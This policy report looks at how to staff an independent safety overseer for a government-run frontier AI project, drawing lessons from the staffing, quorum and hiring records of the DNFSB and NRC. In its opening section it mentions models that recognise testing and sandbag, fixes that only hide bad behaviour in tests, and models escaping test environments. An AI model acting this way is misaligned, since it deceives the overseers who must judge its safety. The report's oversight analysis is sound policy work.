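# Staffing an independent safety overseer for a government-run frontier AI project

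## What is the overseer, and why is it hard to staff?

An independent safety overseer for a government-run AI project would be a public body, outside the project's chain of command, that checks whether the project is safe and reports what it finds. The project would be a state programme that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of its day) under official secrecy. Neither exists today, and private companies build the leading models.

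*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most useful picture of the project. It draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance about a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. The government might do this through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the supply of scarce materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defence contracts. It could then deprive private training runs of computing power without formally nationalising any company, though the legal basis for this is contested. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no view on whether centralisation is wise, and reports that experts disagree about how likely it is. The idea has some official backing. In 2024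 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Current American arrangements fall well short of either body. Officials have compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project too, but it is a publicly announced program to use AI in science. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the Energy Department picked its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026. In October 2026, President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force has 120 days to write a report, is to recommend steps the government can take under existing powers, and answers to the president and his chief of staff, as Cybernews reported in *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It is therefore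 a White House policy task force. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, and the review of companies' work rests on a voluntary accord, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

Hastings-Woodhouse would give the project a civilian board of technical experts, with power from Congress to approve or block the largest training runs and the internal use of new models. Her main precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency that advises on safety at US nuclear weapons sites. But her board is part of the project's leadership, and her auditors and risk monitors also work inside the project. An independent overseer would be outside the project. With or without a veto, it would need staff who can form their own view of the project's safety, which is demanding.

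### Why the overseer needs experts of its own

Suppose the project wants to use a new model in its own research. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, the technical team would first present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The team that wants to proceed produces both the argument and the evidence. An official without a background in machine learning can check that the file is complete and that the right people signed it, but cannot tell whether the tests were any good.

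Weak tests of AI models can fail in less predictable ways than weak tests in most other fields. There is some evidence that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that can do so may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A fix may also suppress a bad behaviour in the tests without removing its cause. A reviewer has to know about these problems to ask about them. Outside academics, rival laboratories and journalists can scrutinise a published claim about a commercial model, but they would never see the claims made inside a classified project. The overseer's staff might therefore be the only people without a stake in the result who read the evidence.

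An overseer needs both authority and technical expertise. Federal inspectors general can demand records and issue subpoenas, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, can examine how a programme spends public money. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks both could help, but that neither is likely to have the technical depth to stress-test the project's risk management. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee of 1945 took advice from four eminent physicists, who had the expertise but were not full members and could not make binding recommendations.

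The overseer could stay small by contracting out for some of its expertise, but this would only partly solve the staffing problem. Independent groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, already do related work. But contractors who read classified training records need clearance too, and the overseer's own staff still have to judge whether the contractors' work is sound. METR has also done evaluations commissioned by OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff might well end up in the project.

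### The work and the skills it calls for

No agency has written job descriptions for such a body. The table starts from the duties Hastings-Woodhouse gives to her board, auditors and risk monitors. Matching skills to those duties is a matter of judgement.

| Work | What the staff would do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities, such as guiding an amateur through building a bioweapon, and look for deliberate underperformance | Machine-learning engineering, experiment design, knowledge of the hazard (biology, cyber attack) |
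| Reading training plans and incident logs | Judge a training run before it starts; work out what a model did when something went wrong | First-hand experience of training large models |
| Inspecting model internals | Examine a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its internal activity for signs that good test behaviour will not last | Interpretability research, the study of how models compute their answers |
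| Checking security | Look for ways in which a spy could steal the weights or a model could get out of its test environment | Computer and hardware security, insider-threat work |
| Writing findings for decision-makers | State how large the risk is, how sure the staff are and what should change | Risk analysis, audit, plain writing |

Few people could cover more than two of these rows. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people rarely have both audit and AI skills, because AI risk assessment is such a young field. The last row is also harder than it looks, because she wants risk monitors to estimate the probability of each bad outcome at every stage but concedes that nobody has a well-established way to do this.

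The overseer's workload depends on how often the project must stop and show its evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before a model's main training, after it, before internal use, and whenever the model gains access to new systems or data. She also wants a new report each time the project scales up its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set factor. By her account, in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework set that factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. If effective compute grew a thousandfold, a factor of two would mean about ten rounds of testing, a factor of four about five, and a factor of six about four. The number of staff an overseer needs to check every round therefore depends on the factor, which someone else may have set.

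Some of the work would also come without warning. In the emergency procedure that Hastings-Woodhouse sketches, any technical employee can halt a training run, and must then justify the halt to the auditors and risk monitors within about an hour. An overseer that wanted a say in whether to resume would need qualified people on call at all times. She also proposes cutting the data centres off from outside networks, so many of those people would probably have to work on site. That would rule out remote work, a perk that might otherwise help make up for a public salary.

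### Clearances, compartments and posts

The staff cannot begin any of this work until they are allowed to see the material. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The United States has three basic levels, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2020) explains by the harm a leak could do: measurable damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and grave damage for Top Secret.

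The Energy Department runs a parallel system for nuclear matters. Its "Q" authorisation gives access to the most sensitive nuclear information and material, and a lower grade, "L", gives access to less. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), a Top Secret clearance does not confer a Q. Both require the same tier of background investigation, however. An overseer's staff might need a Q if the project were in one of the department's laboratories, or if they had to test what information a model can provide about weapons design.

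In Britain the two levels that matter here are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). According to the UK government's *National security vetting* (2024), SC allows long-term, uncontrolled access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret, while DV allows frequent, uncontrolled access to Top Secret. SC relies mainly on a questionnaire and on criminal, credit and Security Service records. DV adds a full review of the person's finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees.

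A clearance alone does not give its holder access to classified files. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) explain in the RAND guide *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* that the holder also needs a sponsoring agency, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. Some information is further restricted to compartments, which require separate permission. In the US these are called Sensitive Compartmented Information and Special Access Programs, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the main US investigator of applicants, confirms in its *FAQs* that each needs special approval. Britain marks comparable material with codewords, and any access to Top Secret codeword material requires DV. A secret AI project would very likely sit inside a compartment, so an expert with the country's highest clearance could still be unable to read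 any of its training logs.

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) divides the clearance process into three stages. In initiation, an agency nominates a candidate, who fills in a long questionnaire. In investigation, investigators check records and, where the level requires it, conduct interviews. In adjudication, an official weighs the file and decides. American adjudicators use 13 guidelines, which cover areas including foreign influence, money, drug use, criminal conduct and outside activities. Very few facts disqualify a person automatically, because the adjudicator has to consider the person's whole life history. The main exception is citizenship, as only US citizens can hold a US clearance. The Energy Department gives non-citizens limited access only in rare cases, when it urgently needs an unusual skill and cannot find a qualified citizen.

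An employer has to make a conditional job offer before the clearance process starts, so the expert must choose the overseer and then wait. The wait for an initial Top Secret clearance lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, GAO found, although investigations have since sped up. An overseer under the Energy Department's rules could not clear promising people early, because the department forbids its offices to process clearances merely to build a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for unspecified classified work.

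Two personnel terms will come up often. The excepted service is the part of the US civil service that agencies fill outside the standard competitive process. It includes many intelligence posts, and an overseer would probably want to use it. Agencies count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time employees make one FTE. The count includes staff who don't yet have access, such as a new recruit who spends eight months waiting for a clearance.

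### Four conditions on one candidate

A useful recruit must be an expert, be able to get a security clearance, be willing to accept public-sector pay, and have no conflict of interest serious enough to make them unfit to judge the project.

Knowing machine learning is not enough to meet the first condition. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a good publication record as a qualification to assess catastrophic risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the field, and informal polling at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". The survey is small, the polling is weak evidence, and both may be out of date now that the subject gets so much attention. Still, building models and judging their dangers seem to be different skills. The difference matters more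 because the project would be hiring from the same pool, and may already have absorbed most of the companies' staff.

Disabling conflicts of interest include owning shares in a company that supplies the project, having a pending job offer from one, and having built the system under review. Many of the people who have trained frontier models will have at least one of these conflicts. Some can be resolved if the recruit sells the shares or stays out of a particular case. But each recusal leaves the team with one fewer specialist for that case, when it may have only two or three.

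The pool then shrinks by multiplication. Let *E* be the number of people expert enough to do the work, *c* the share of them who could get a clearance, *w* the share of those who would take the job at the pay on offer, and *f* the share of the remainder who are free of disabling conflicts. The number of possible recruits is

*N* = *E* × *c* × *w* × *f*

The numbers in this illustration are invented. If the country has 2,000 experts and half could get a clearance, 1,000 remain. If one in ten of those would accept the job, 100 remain. If 60% of those have no disabling conflict, the overseer has 60 people to choose from across all five kinds of work in the table. It still has to find and persuade them before anyone else does.

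The result is too sensitive to its inputs to serve as an estimate. With *c* anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, *w* from 0.03 to 0.3 and *f* from 0.4 to 0.8, the same 2,000 experts yield anything from about 7 candidates to about 340. The formula is more useful for comparing the conditions. Removing one multiplies the pool by one over its share, so in the example removing the clearance condition would double the 60 candidates, while removing the pay condition would raise the number tenfold. Effort should go first to whichever share is smallest, and the shares have to be measured to find out which that is.

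Each share in the formula applies only to the people who passed the earlier conditions. Using averages for the whole profession would be a mistake because the conditions interact. Someone made rich by company stock can afford to take a public salary, but is also more likely to have a conflict of interest. A researcher at a non-profit may be both willing and unconflicted, which makes the pool larger than an estimate based on averages. Defence testing specialists, whom Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends, will often already hold a clearance, though fewer of them are likely to have trained a large model.

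## What does the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's record show?

The DNFSB is the closest existing equivalent to an independent safety overseer for a government-run AI project. It has generally found engineers who can check the safety of secret government work. It has had far more trouble keeping its leadership in place, and since October 2025 it has had only one of the five board members the law calls for.

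### Why Congress put it outside the Energy Department

The Energy Department runs the sites where the United States builds, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons, and it also regulates safety there. During the Cold War the government shielded these sites from independent oversight to maximise production, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm.

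Congress created the DNFSB in 1988. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) recounts that accidents at the civilian reactors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had by then eroded public trust, and that lawmakers doubted the Department of Energy could keep its own sites safe without outside oversight. GAO suggests that, by choosing an external body, Congress may have been admitting that internal overseers would trade safety against output. Managers of a state AI project would face much the same temptation if they felt they were racing a rival country.

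Five board members lead the agency. The President nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety and bars them from working for or having a significant financial relationship with the Energy Department or its contractors. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose.

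### What it can and cannot do

The board's main tool is a formal recommendation to the Secretary of Energy. The board first sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments, then sends the final text and publishes it. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation in writing, and the answer is also public. After a rejection, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The Secretary then makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports them to Congress. After an acceptance, the Secretary has 90 days to write an implementation plan and a year to carry it out or explain the delay. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the President makes the decision.

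The board can also hold hearings, issue subpoenas, investigate incidents and station inspectors at any site. It can impose reporting requirements that oblige the Secretary to answer its questions, even when the answers are classified. But it cannot write regulations or fine anyone. It reviews the design of every new facility before construction starts, but by law the review cannot delay construction. The Secretary can therefore overrule the board on almost anything, but must do so publicly.

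This has been enough to get some hazards fixed. Workers at the Pantex plant in Texas assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The DNFSB's Recommendation 2019-1 led the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, to replace ceilings there so that debris was less likely to fall on nuclear explosives. The DNFSB also noticed that new fire-suppression systems at Pantex had cast-iron fittings, which tend to fail in earthquakes. Its follow-up questions revealed the same fittings in the design of a plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the contractors removed them before any were installed. Both examples come from the DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), which was written to win funding, but they are specific enough to check.

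The DNFSB rarely issues formal recommendations and relies mostly on letters. GAO found that the board sent 20 letters identifying safety issues in fiscal 2024, half of which included a reporting requirement. One letter questioned the assumption, in the Savannah River plant's design, that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before they received any radiation. An official who only checked that the safety analysis was complete would probably have accepted this assumption.

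The board's letters can also fail to produce action. In 2024 the board warned that nobody had evaluated whether the faults running through an underground laboratory in Nevada could rupture in an earthquake, although people had known about some of them since at least 1989. The Energy Department replied that NNSA was developing plans to investigate. At a conference in April 2026, the board said there had still been no substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026).

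### Size and cost

The DNFSB covers about 100 facilities at ten active sites. The table shows its actual figures for fiscal 2025 and its request for fiscal 2027. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 106 | 120 |
| FTEs | 112 | 120 |
| Total budget | $42.6 million | $45.0 million |
| Pay and benefits | $29.3 million | $31.6 million |
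| Pay and benefits per FTE | about $262,000 | about $263,000 |
| Total budget per FTE | about $380,000 | $375,000 |

The 2025 column has more FTEs than positions, probably because the staff shrank during the year and positions are usually counted on a single date.

Pay and benefits take up 70% of the request, or $263,000 per head. That figure includes the employer's contributions and averages engineers together with lawyers and administrators, so it is not a salary. For planning a new body, $375,000 per head is the better number because it also covers rent, travel, computer systems and contracted services, though it leaves out the cost of setting up. The government's property agency estimated that moving the DNFSB out of its present offices would cost $25.8 million, more than half its annual budget.

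About 80 of the 120 FTEs would be technical staff, or eight for each site if they were spread evenly. The other 40 would be board members, lawyers, and people who handle security, personnel, contracts and computing. An overseer on this model would need to plan for one such person for every two machine-learning experts. The DNFSB keeps the number of support staff down by paying others to do some of the work, including the background investigations for its employees' clearances.

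### How it recruits

Congress first capped the agency at 100 full-time-equivalent employees, raised the cap to 150 in 1991, and has set it at 130 since October 2015, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The agency had 106 positions in fiscal 2025, so the cap is not currently limiting its size. It has not grown much in a decade. It had 116 employees after a round of hiring in 2016, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB Staffs Up, Replaces Top Lawyer, and Adds CIO* (2016).

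The law gives the DNFSB several ways to bring in expertise. Since 1990 it has been able to hire scientific and technical staff, but not lawyers or administrators, under an authority that the Atomic Energy Act originally gave the Atomic Energy Commission for its own staff. The board can also hire consultants for short periods at rates it considers reasonable, borrow employees from other agencies if those agencies agree, and sign agreements with outside groups of experts without a competitive tender. An AI overseer would want all of these powers, especially the last, because few organisations can test a frontier model and a tender could take months.

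Most of the technical staff have master's degrees and many have doctorates. Many also have practical experience in the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, the nuclear weapons field or the civilian power industry. The agency has also been seeking applicants for its Professional Development Program.

The Navy is a particularly good source of recruits, because a former naval reactor engineer is likely to do well on every condition in the formula for the pool of candidates. Such a person has the training, has probably held a clearance and is used to government pay. A conflict of interest is also unlikely, because the statute puts the naval propulsion programme outside the DNFSB's remit, whereas recruits from the weapons complex may well have to inspect their former employer.

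The agency's record on keeping staff is harder to judge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power, and its Office of the Inspector General (OIG) also audits the DNFSB. NRC OIG's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) has no figures for attrition, vacancies or time to hire. The budget implies a rough vacancy rate of 12%, since the 106 positions in fiscal 2025 were 14 short of the 120 the agency wants. The DNFSB was concerned enough about senior departures to study their effects and draw up a plan to limit the damage. GAO found that it has since largely kept its promise to fill those posts.

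### The morale crisis of 2018

In 2018 two outside reviews found the agency in poor shape. The Inspector General conducted one, and the DNFSB hired the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit that advises government bodies, to conduct the other. According to GAO's summary, both traced much of the trouble to the board members, whose relations with each other were divisive and dysfunctional. Internal communication was also poor. The board and staff lost confidence in each other, and outsiders began to question whether the agency could still do its job. Its 2017 score for employee engagement and satisfaction was around 39 out of 100.

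The agency had competent people and made them miserable. These problems had little to do with pay or with a shortage of nuclear engineers. The agency later recovered, and by 2024 the score had risen to 70. In between, all but one of the board members serving in 2018 left. The agency also appointed an executive director to run daily operations, as Congress had required, and board members moved from written votes towards discussion. The record doesn't show which change helped most, though the departures seem a likely candidate given what the reviews had found.

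In 2025, GAO judged that the agency had fully met 36 of the 41 recommendations it counted from outside reviewers, although the Inspector General's office had yet to formally close four of its own. The other five all come from NAPA and concern staffing and management: workforce planning, empty board seats, the division of work between members and staff, internal communication, and procedures. Almost 60% of the agency's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024 because urgent safety work took priority.

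The DNFSB's workforce plan (a "human capital plan" in federal language) shows how hard workforce planning is for a small agency. The DNFSB finished its first plan in late 2024, after 18 months of drafting and 36 years after the agency was created. The plan set goals but gave no deadlines and assigned no one to meet them. In February 2025 the agency withdrew it to bring it into line with an executive order, and four months later officials did not know when they would reissue it. From August 2022 to December 2023, the agency had no permanent executive director, who might have moved the work along.

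An agency of this size can lose a lot of capacity when one manager leaves. An AI overseer would recruit in a much tighter market and could not wait decades for a workforce plan. It would need the plan before hiring anyone, with a named person responsible for each kind of specialist.

### A board with one member

Three members make a quorum, the minimum for the board to use its full powers. It last had all five in 2017.

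| Date | Members | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2 | A resignation costs the board its quorum for the first time |
| July 2024 | 3 | The Senate confirms Patricia Lee, which restores the quorum |
| January 2025 | 2 | The chair, Joyce Connery, retires and the quorum goes again |
| October 2025 | 1 | Thomas Summers, the acting chair, reaches the end of his second term |

Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). In November the Arms Control Association was still criticising the White House for failing to nominate enough people.

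The law contains a partial remedy for a lost quorum. For up to a year, the chair can use the board's powers in consultation with another member, and can issue a recommendation if that member agrees. The most recent recommendation that GAO could find dates from January 2024, in the middle of the first gap, when the board had two members, so the remedy seems to have worked then. It cannot work with only one member, because nobody else is there to agree, and the year ran out at the end of January 2026 anyway.

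An earlier reform made matters worse. In late 2019, in response to the board's trouble in 2018, Congress stopped letting members stay on after their terms ended, except where a departure would cost the board its quorum. DNFSB officials told GAO that the aim was to ensure turnover among members who were not cooperating. By October 2025 the board had already lost its quorum, so the exception did not apply and Summers had to go, leaving the board with one member, as Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported.

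Replacing members is slow. Both members serving in 2025 had waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had already lost nearly two years of hers when she took office. She cannot serve a second term, because the law allows one only for members whom the Senate confirmed more than two years into their first, and she was confirmed about three months too early. Her term ends in October 2027, so if a nomination sent to the Senate at the end of 2026 took as long as hers did, the board could be empty by the time the new member arrived. The law requires the President to nominate someone within 180 days of a term's end or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but it sets no penalty for doing neither.

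The staff have kept working. Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to them, including the power to issue reporting requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. In an April 2026 letter, Lee (2026) used that power to give the Energy Department 30 days to account for overdue answers and outstanding requests for access. After a fire at Savannah River in October 2026, the agency reported that an extinguisher had failed and that some emergency crews had been slow to get through security because their badges lacked the right designations. La Nación covered the findings in *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*, so the agency can still bring a safety failure to public attention.

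The authority of those findings is doubtful. GAO concluded that after a year without a quorum the agency could offer little more than non-binding advice. DNFSB officials feared that the Energy Department would take their letters less seriously without a full board of experts behind them, but department officials told GAO that the state of the board made no difference to day-to-day dealings. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that relations have since worsened over access to records, but nothing so far shows that the empty seats are the reason.

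### Losses inside the Energy Department

The DNFSB's own staff has held up better than the federal staff who supervise the sites. The starkest figures come from Hanford, the former plutonium works in Washington State, where contractors are carrying out a cleanup costing nearly $3 billion a year. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026), drawing on a GAO report on the department's cleanup office, reports that the number of federal employees at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025. Those figures give a loss of 31%, less than the 37% in the headline. Most of those who left accepted paid leave in exchange for resigning, and the department also dismissed probationary staff. The losses included 29 engineers and scientists whom GAO considered critical to the mission.

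A hiring freeze then made it hard to replace them. Hanford had 175 open posts, a 46% vacancy rate, and a target of only 22 new federal staff for the year. Across all cleanup sites, 59 of the vacant posts were key to safety. Officials in the cleanup office worried that overworked staff would burn out and that safety would suffer, though no work had yet stopped for lack of people.

New recruits cannot quickly fill these gaps. A Hanford employee with two to five years in the job may still count as a new hire, and a project director can need up to ten years to qualify fully for certain projects. In the meantime, the department has hired support contractors and moved some tasks to the site operators that federal staff are there to supervise. The contractors also have staffing problems. According to NRC OIG, in 2025 the DNFSB reviewed three programmes for preventing accidental chain reactions and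 found that poor retention had affected safety controls.

An overseer's workload therefore depends partly on how well staffed the project's own safety team is. If that team shrinks, the overseer has more problems to find and fewer people to ask. In a government AI project, the overseer and the safety team could shrink at the same time, because a hiring freeze or resignation scheme may apply to the whole executive branch. The DNFSB is independent of the Energy Department but still belongs to that branch, which is why it had to withdraw its workforce plan because of an executive order.

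### What carries over to an AI overseer

The board's quorum problem is the part of its record that applies most directly to an AI overseer, because it has nothing to do with nuclear engineering. Any overseer led by a few political appointees could lose its powers in the same way, even with its expert staff still in place. A reasonable remedy would be to let members stay after their terms end until their successors arrive, but only for a limited time. Without a limit, the quarrelling board of 2018 might have lasted for years. Congress could also give the senior career official a few essential powers, such as demanding documents, to use whenever the board has no quorum.

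The DNFSB's size is a weaker guide. Its staff examine buildings, equipment and procedures, and the law expressly leaves the safety of the weapons themselves to others. An AI overseer would have to judge the model itself, and no one has shown that 80 specialists would be enough. The DNFSB also spends only $5.3 million a year on all its information technology, so its budget includes nothing comparable to the cost of running large models.

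Recruitment would be harder for an AI overseer than for the DNFSB. The Navy trains reactor engineers at public expense, and the DNFSB can hire them without taking them from the organisation it oversees. Frontier AI has no comparable military training programme, so the overseer would compete with the project for people from the same few companies. Universities, non-profits and defence testing offices are the nearest equivalent to the Navy, but people there get much less practice with frontier models.

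The DNFSB came across the weakness of cast-iron fittings at Los Alamos in 2016, and the knowledge was still useful eight years later. When expertise lasts that long, it makes sense to spend ten years training someone. Machine learning changes faster, and a specialist who stopped doing research after joining the overseer might be out of date within a year or two. Long service is therefore worth less in an AI overseer than in a nuclear one, unless the staff can keep working on current models.

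The formal procedure would in any case be too slow for an AI project. Even if the Secretary agrees at once and asks for no extensions, the deadlines allow 165 days between the draft recommendation and the implementation plan, and another year for the work. Recommendation 2019-1 stayed open until January 2025, and an AI project would have replaced its model several times by then. The procedure also gets its force from publication, and the statute exempts classified information. The DNFSB can publish a good deal about ceilings and pipe fittings, but an overseer working inside a classified compartment might be able to publish almost nothing.

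## What does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record show?

The NRC can stop a company from building or running a civilian reactor by refusing it a licence. The DNFSB can only advise, so the NRC is the better guide to an AI overseer with a veto over training runs. The NRC is also more than twenty times larger. It grew by about a third between 2006 and 2010 and has since shrunk by almost two fifths, so its record gives some idea of how fast a technical regulator can gain and lose expertise.

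### How it differs from the DNFSB

The NRC has five commissioners, and all of them testified to Congress in spring 2026, when the DNFSB had only one board member. They defended a request for $892.3 million and 2,606 FTEs for fiscal 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). That is about $342,000 per FTE, close to the DNFSB's $375,000, so cost per head may depend little on an agency's size. But this compares only two agencies, both of which hire nuclear engineers, and machine-learning specialists would probably cost more.

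Industry fees fund most of the NRC's budget. In its fiscal 2026 request, the NRC (2025) planned to recover $819.4 million of $971.5 million, or 84%, from these fees.

The NRC also has its own personnel system, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) traces to 1974, when Congress created the NRC to take over part of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. Congress kept the Atomic Energy Act provisions that had let the older agency hire without following the civil service laws, so most NRC posts are in the excepted service. The DNFSB has similar freedom, but only for scientific and technical staff.

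An AI overseer would probably want the NRC's broader version of the exemption from the civil service laws, but should not expect it to make hiring fast. The exemption removes some legal hurdles, but an agency can still create a slow process of its own. According to FEDweek, the NRC's Inspector General found that hiring took 148 days on average and involved eight steps, and warned that applicants might take other offers in the meantime.

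### The hiring surge of the 2000s

In 2005 Congress passed an energy act with incentives to build nuclear plants. No company had ordered a new American reactor for nearly three decades. GAO's *Human Capital* (2007) reported that the NRC expected at least 20 applications, covering 29 reactors, starting in October 2007. About a third of the agency's staff with mission-critical skills would be eligible to retire by 2010, so it had to replace people and expand at the same time.

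The NRC planned to grow from 3,000 employees to 4,000 by early 2008. Allowing for departures, it needed about 1,300 hires, and 400 had signed up by September 2006, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear agency goes on hiring spree* (2006). GAO thought the agency needed to hire 300 to 400 people a year through at least 2010. At that rate, 1,300 hires would take three to four years. The NRC reached about 4,000 staff in 2010, two years later than planned.

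GAO found that the NRC competed for recruits by tracking salaries in the disciplines it needed most and recruiting more actively at universities. But it could not fill its new licensing office, the Office of New Reactors, with recruits alone. In mid-2007 the office had 306 employees, with 57 more due by the end of September. Only about a third had joined the agency in the past year, according to Government Executive's *Power Play* (2007). The rest had transferred from elsewhere in the NRC, mostly from the office responsible for reactors already in operation, which still had 547 people but had probably lost more than 100 to the new office. The agency was also having trouble finding space for everyone.

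Shortly before the applications were due, GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007) concluded that the NRC had hired many people but had not finished several key elements of its preparations, which left doubts about whether it could manage the workload.

Training capacity probably limited this growth. New graduates cannot judge a reactor design on their own, and the two-to-one mix in the Office of New Reactors suggests that managers wanted experienced people around them. But slow hiring or a shortage of desks could also have caused the two-year delay. An AI overseer would find it harder to grow in any case, because it would have no older department to transfer staff from. If it kept to the same mix, 20 experienced founding staff could take on only ten trainees at a time.

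The NRC's current entry-level scheme, the Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network, lasts 18 months and moves recruits through several programme areas, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Staff must also complete technical qualification programmes, of which the agency has more than 80. In the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), its head of personnel said that until about 2024 the agency had no central record of who had completed which programmes. It has since consolidated the records and now lets people skip 29 technical courses if they pass the exam. An overseer with five kinds of specialist could keep such a record from the first day at almost no cost.

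### When the applications fell away

Most of the expected reactors were never built. The NRC took nearly four years to license two of them, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, and companies dropped most of the other applications. The agency kept about 4,000 staff until 2013 and then began to shrink.

| Date | NRC staff | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 3,000 | Hiring surge under way |
| 2010–2013 | about 4,000 | Peak |
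| 2017 | about 3,400 | Expected growth in the industry has not occurred |
| July 2024 | 2,957 | Congress passes new hiring powers |
| June 2026 | 2,477 | After the departures of 2025 and 2026 |

The 2017 figure is calculated from FEDweek, which put the fall from the peak at about 600. The last two figures come from Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which draws on GAO's latest full report to argue that the recent losses did little harm. About two thirds of the fall from the peak happened before July 2024.

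The NRC made some of its early staff cuts sensibly, by drawing up staffing plans, deciding which work mattered most and training people to cover more than one job. But it set no goals for the size or make-up of its workforce beyond the two-year budget cycle, and had no full record of its employees' skills. Government Executive (2017) reported GAO's warning that the agency might cut staff when it needed more people with particular skills. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the NRC was having difficulty hiring and keeping the people it needed to license a new generation of reactors.

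The forecast behind the surge came largely from power companies' plans. Abandoning a plan costs a company much less than it costs a regulator to train, house and later shed a thousand people. An AI project's schedule would be no more reliable than those plans, and it could speed up or slip. The overseer would do better to hire permanent staff for skills it will need however the project develops, and fixed-term staff for uncertain peaks in workload.

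### The hiring powers of the ADVANCE Act

In July 2024, Congress gave the NRC fixed-term posts of this kind through the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The workforce provisions are in section 502 of the act (*118th Congress Public Law 67*). PolicyRisk's *Commission Workforce* summarises the limits, and GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, reports how much the agency has used each power.

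| Power | Limits | Use by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint exceptionally well-qualified people directly to excepted-service posts | 210 people at any one time; no Senior Executive Service posts | None |
| Create fixed-term versions of these posts | Up to four years; 20 appointments a year | None |
| Set their pay outside the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale | Must match experience; no higher than level III of the Executive Schedule, the scale for top officials | None |
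| Pay a hiring bonus | One payment of up to $25,000 | None |
| Pay bonuses for exceptional performance | Set by the statute | 18 staff, $335,000 in total |

The 210 direct appointments equal about 7% of the staff the NRC had when the law passed. Twenty fixed-term appointments a year, each lasting four years, would allow 80 people to serve at once. That is about the size of the DNFSB's whole technical staff, so the same clause could cover every specialist at an overseer of that size. Four-year terms might also suit machine learning, where knowledge goes out of date quickly.

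The NRC has hardly used any of these powers. The 18 bonuses averaged about $18,600. In May 2026 the agency told its commissioners that it had posted some direct-hire vacancies, but GAO still counted the direct-hire power as unused in July. Officials said that they had been reorganising the agency and first wanted a full inventory of their workforce and its gaps. They planned to produce it with a new planning tool, which has been delayed several times and is now due by the end of 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, they also told GAO that raises for selected people would be hard to justify without raising pay across whole job categories, which would probably mean higher fees for applicants.

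A federal hiring freeze, which applied to the NRC until January 2026, explains part of the inaction. The wait for a complete inventory is harder to defend, because managers who have just lost hundreds of colleagues surely know of a few posts that need filling, and 210 appointments would not use up the agency's options. Because of the delay, nobody knows whether the powers work. Officials and most of the outsiders GAO interviewed welcomed the powers but were unsure they would be enough, and the NRC has no measures for judging their effect. GAO made a similar complaint in 2023 about the agency's older recruitment and retention incentives.

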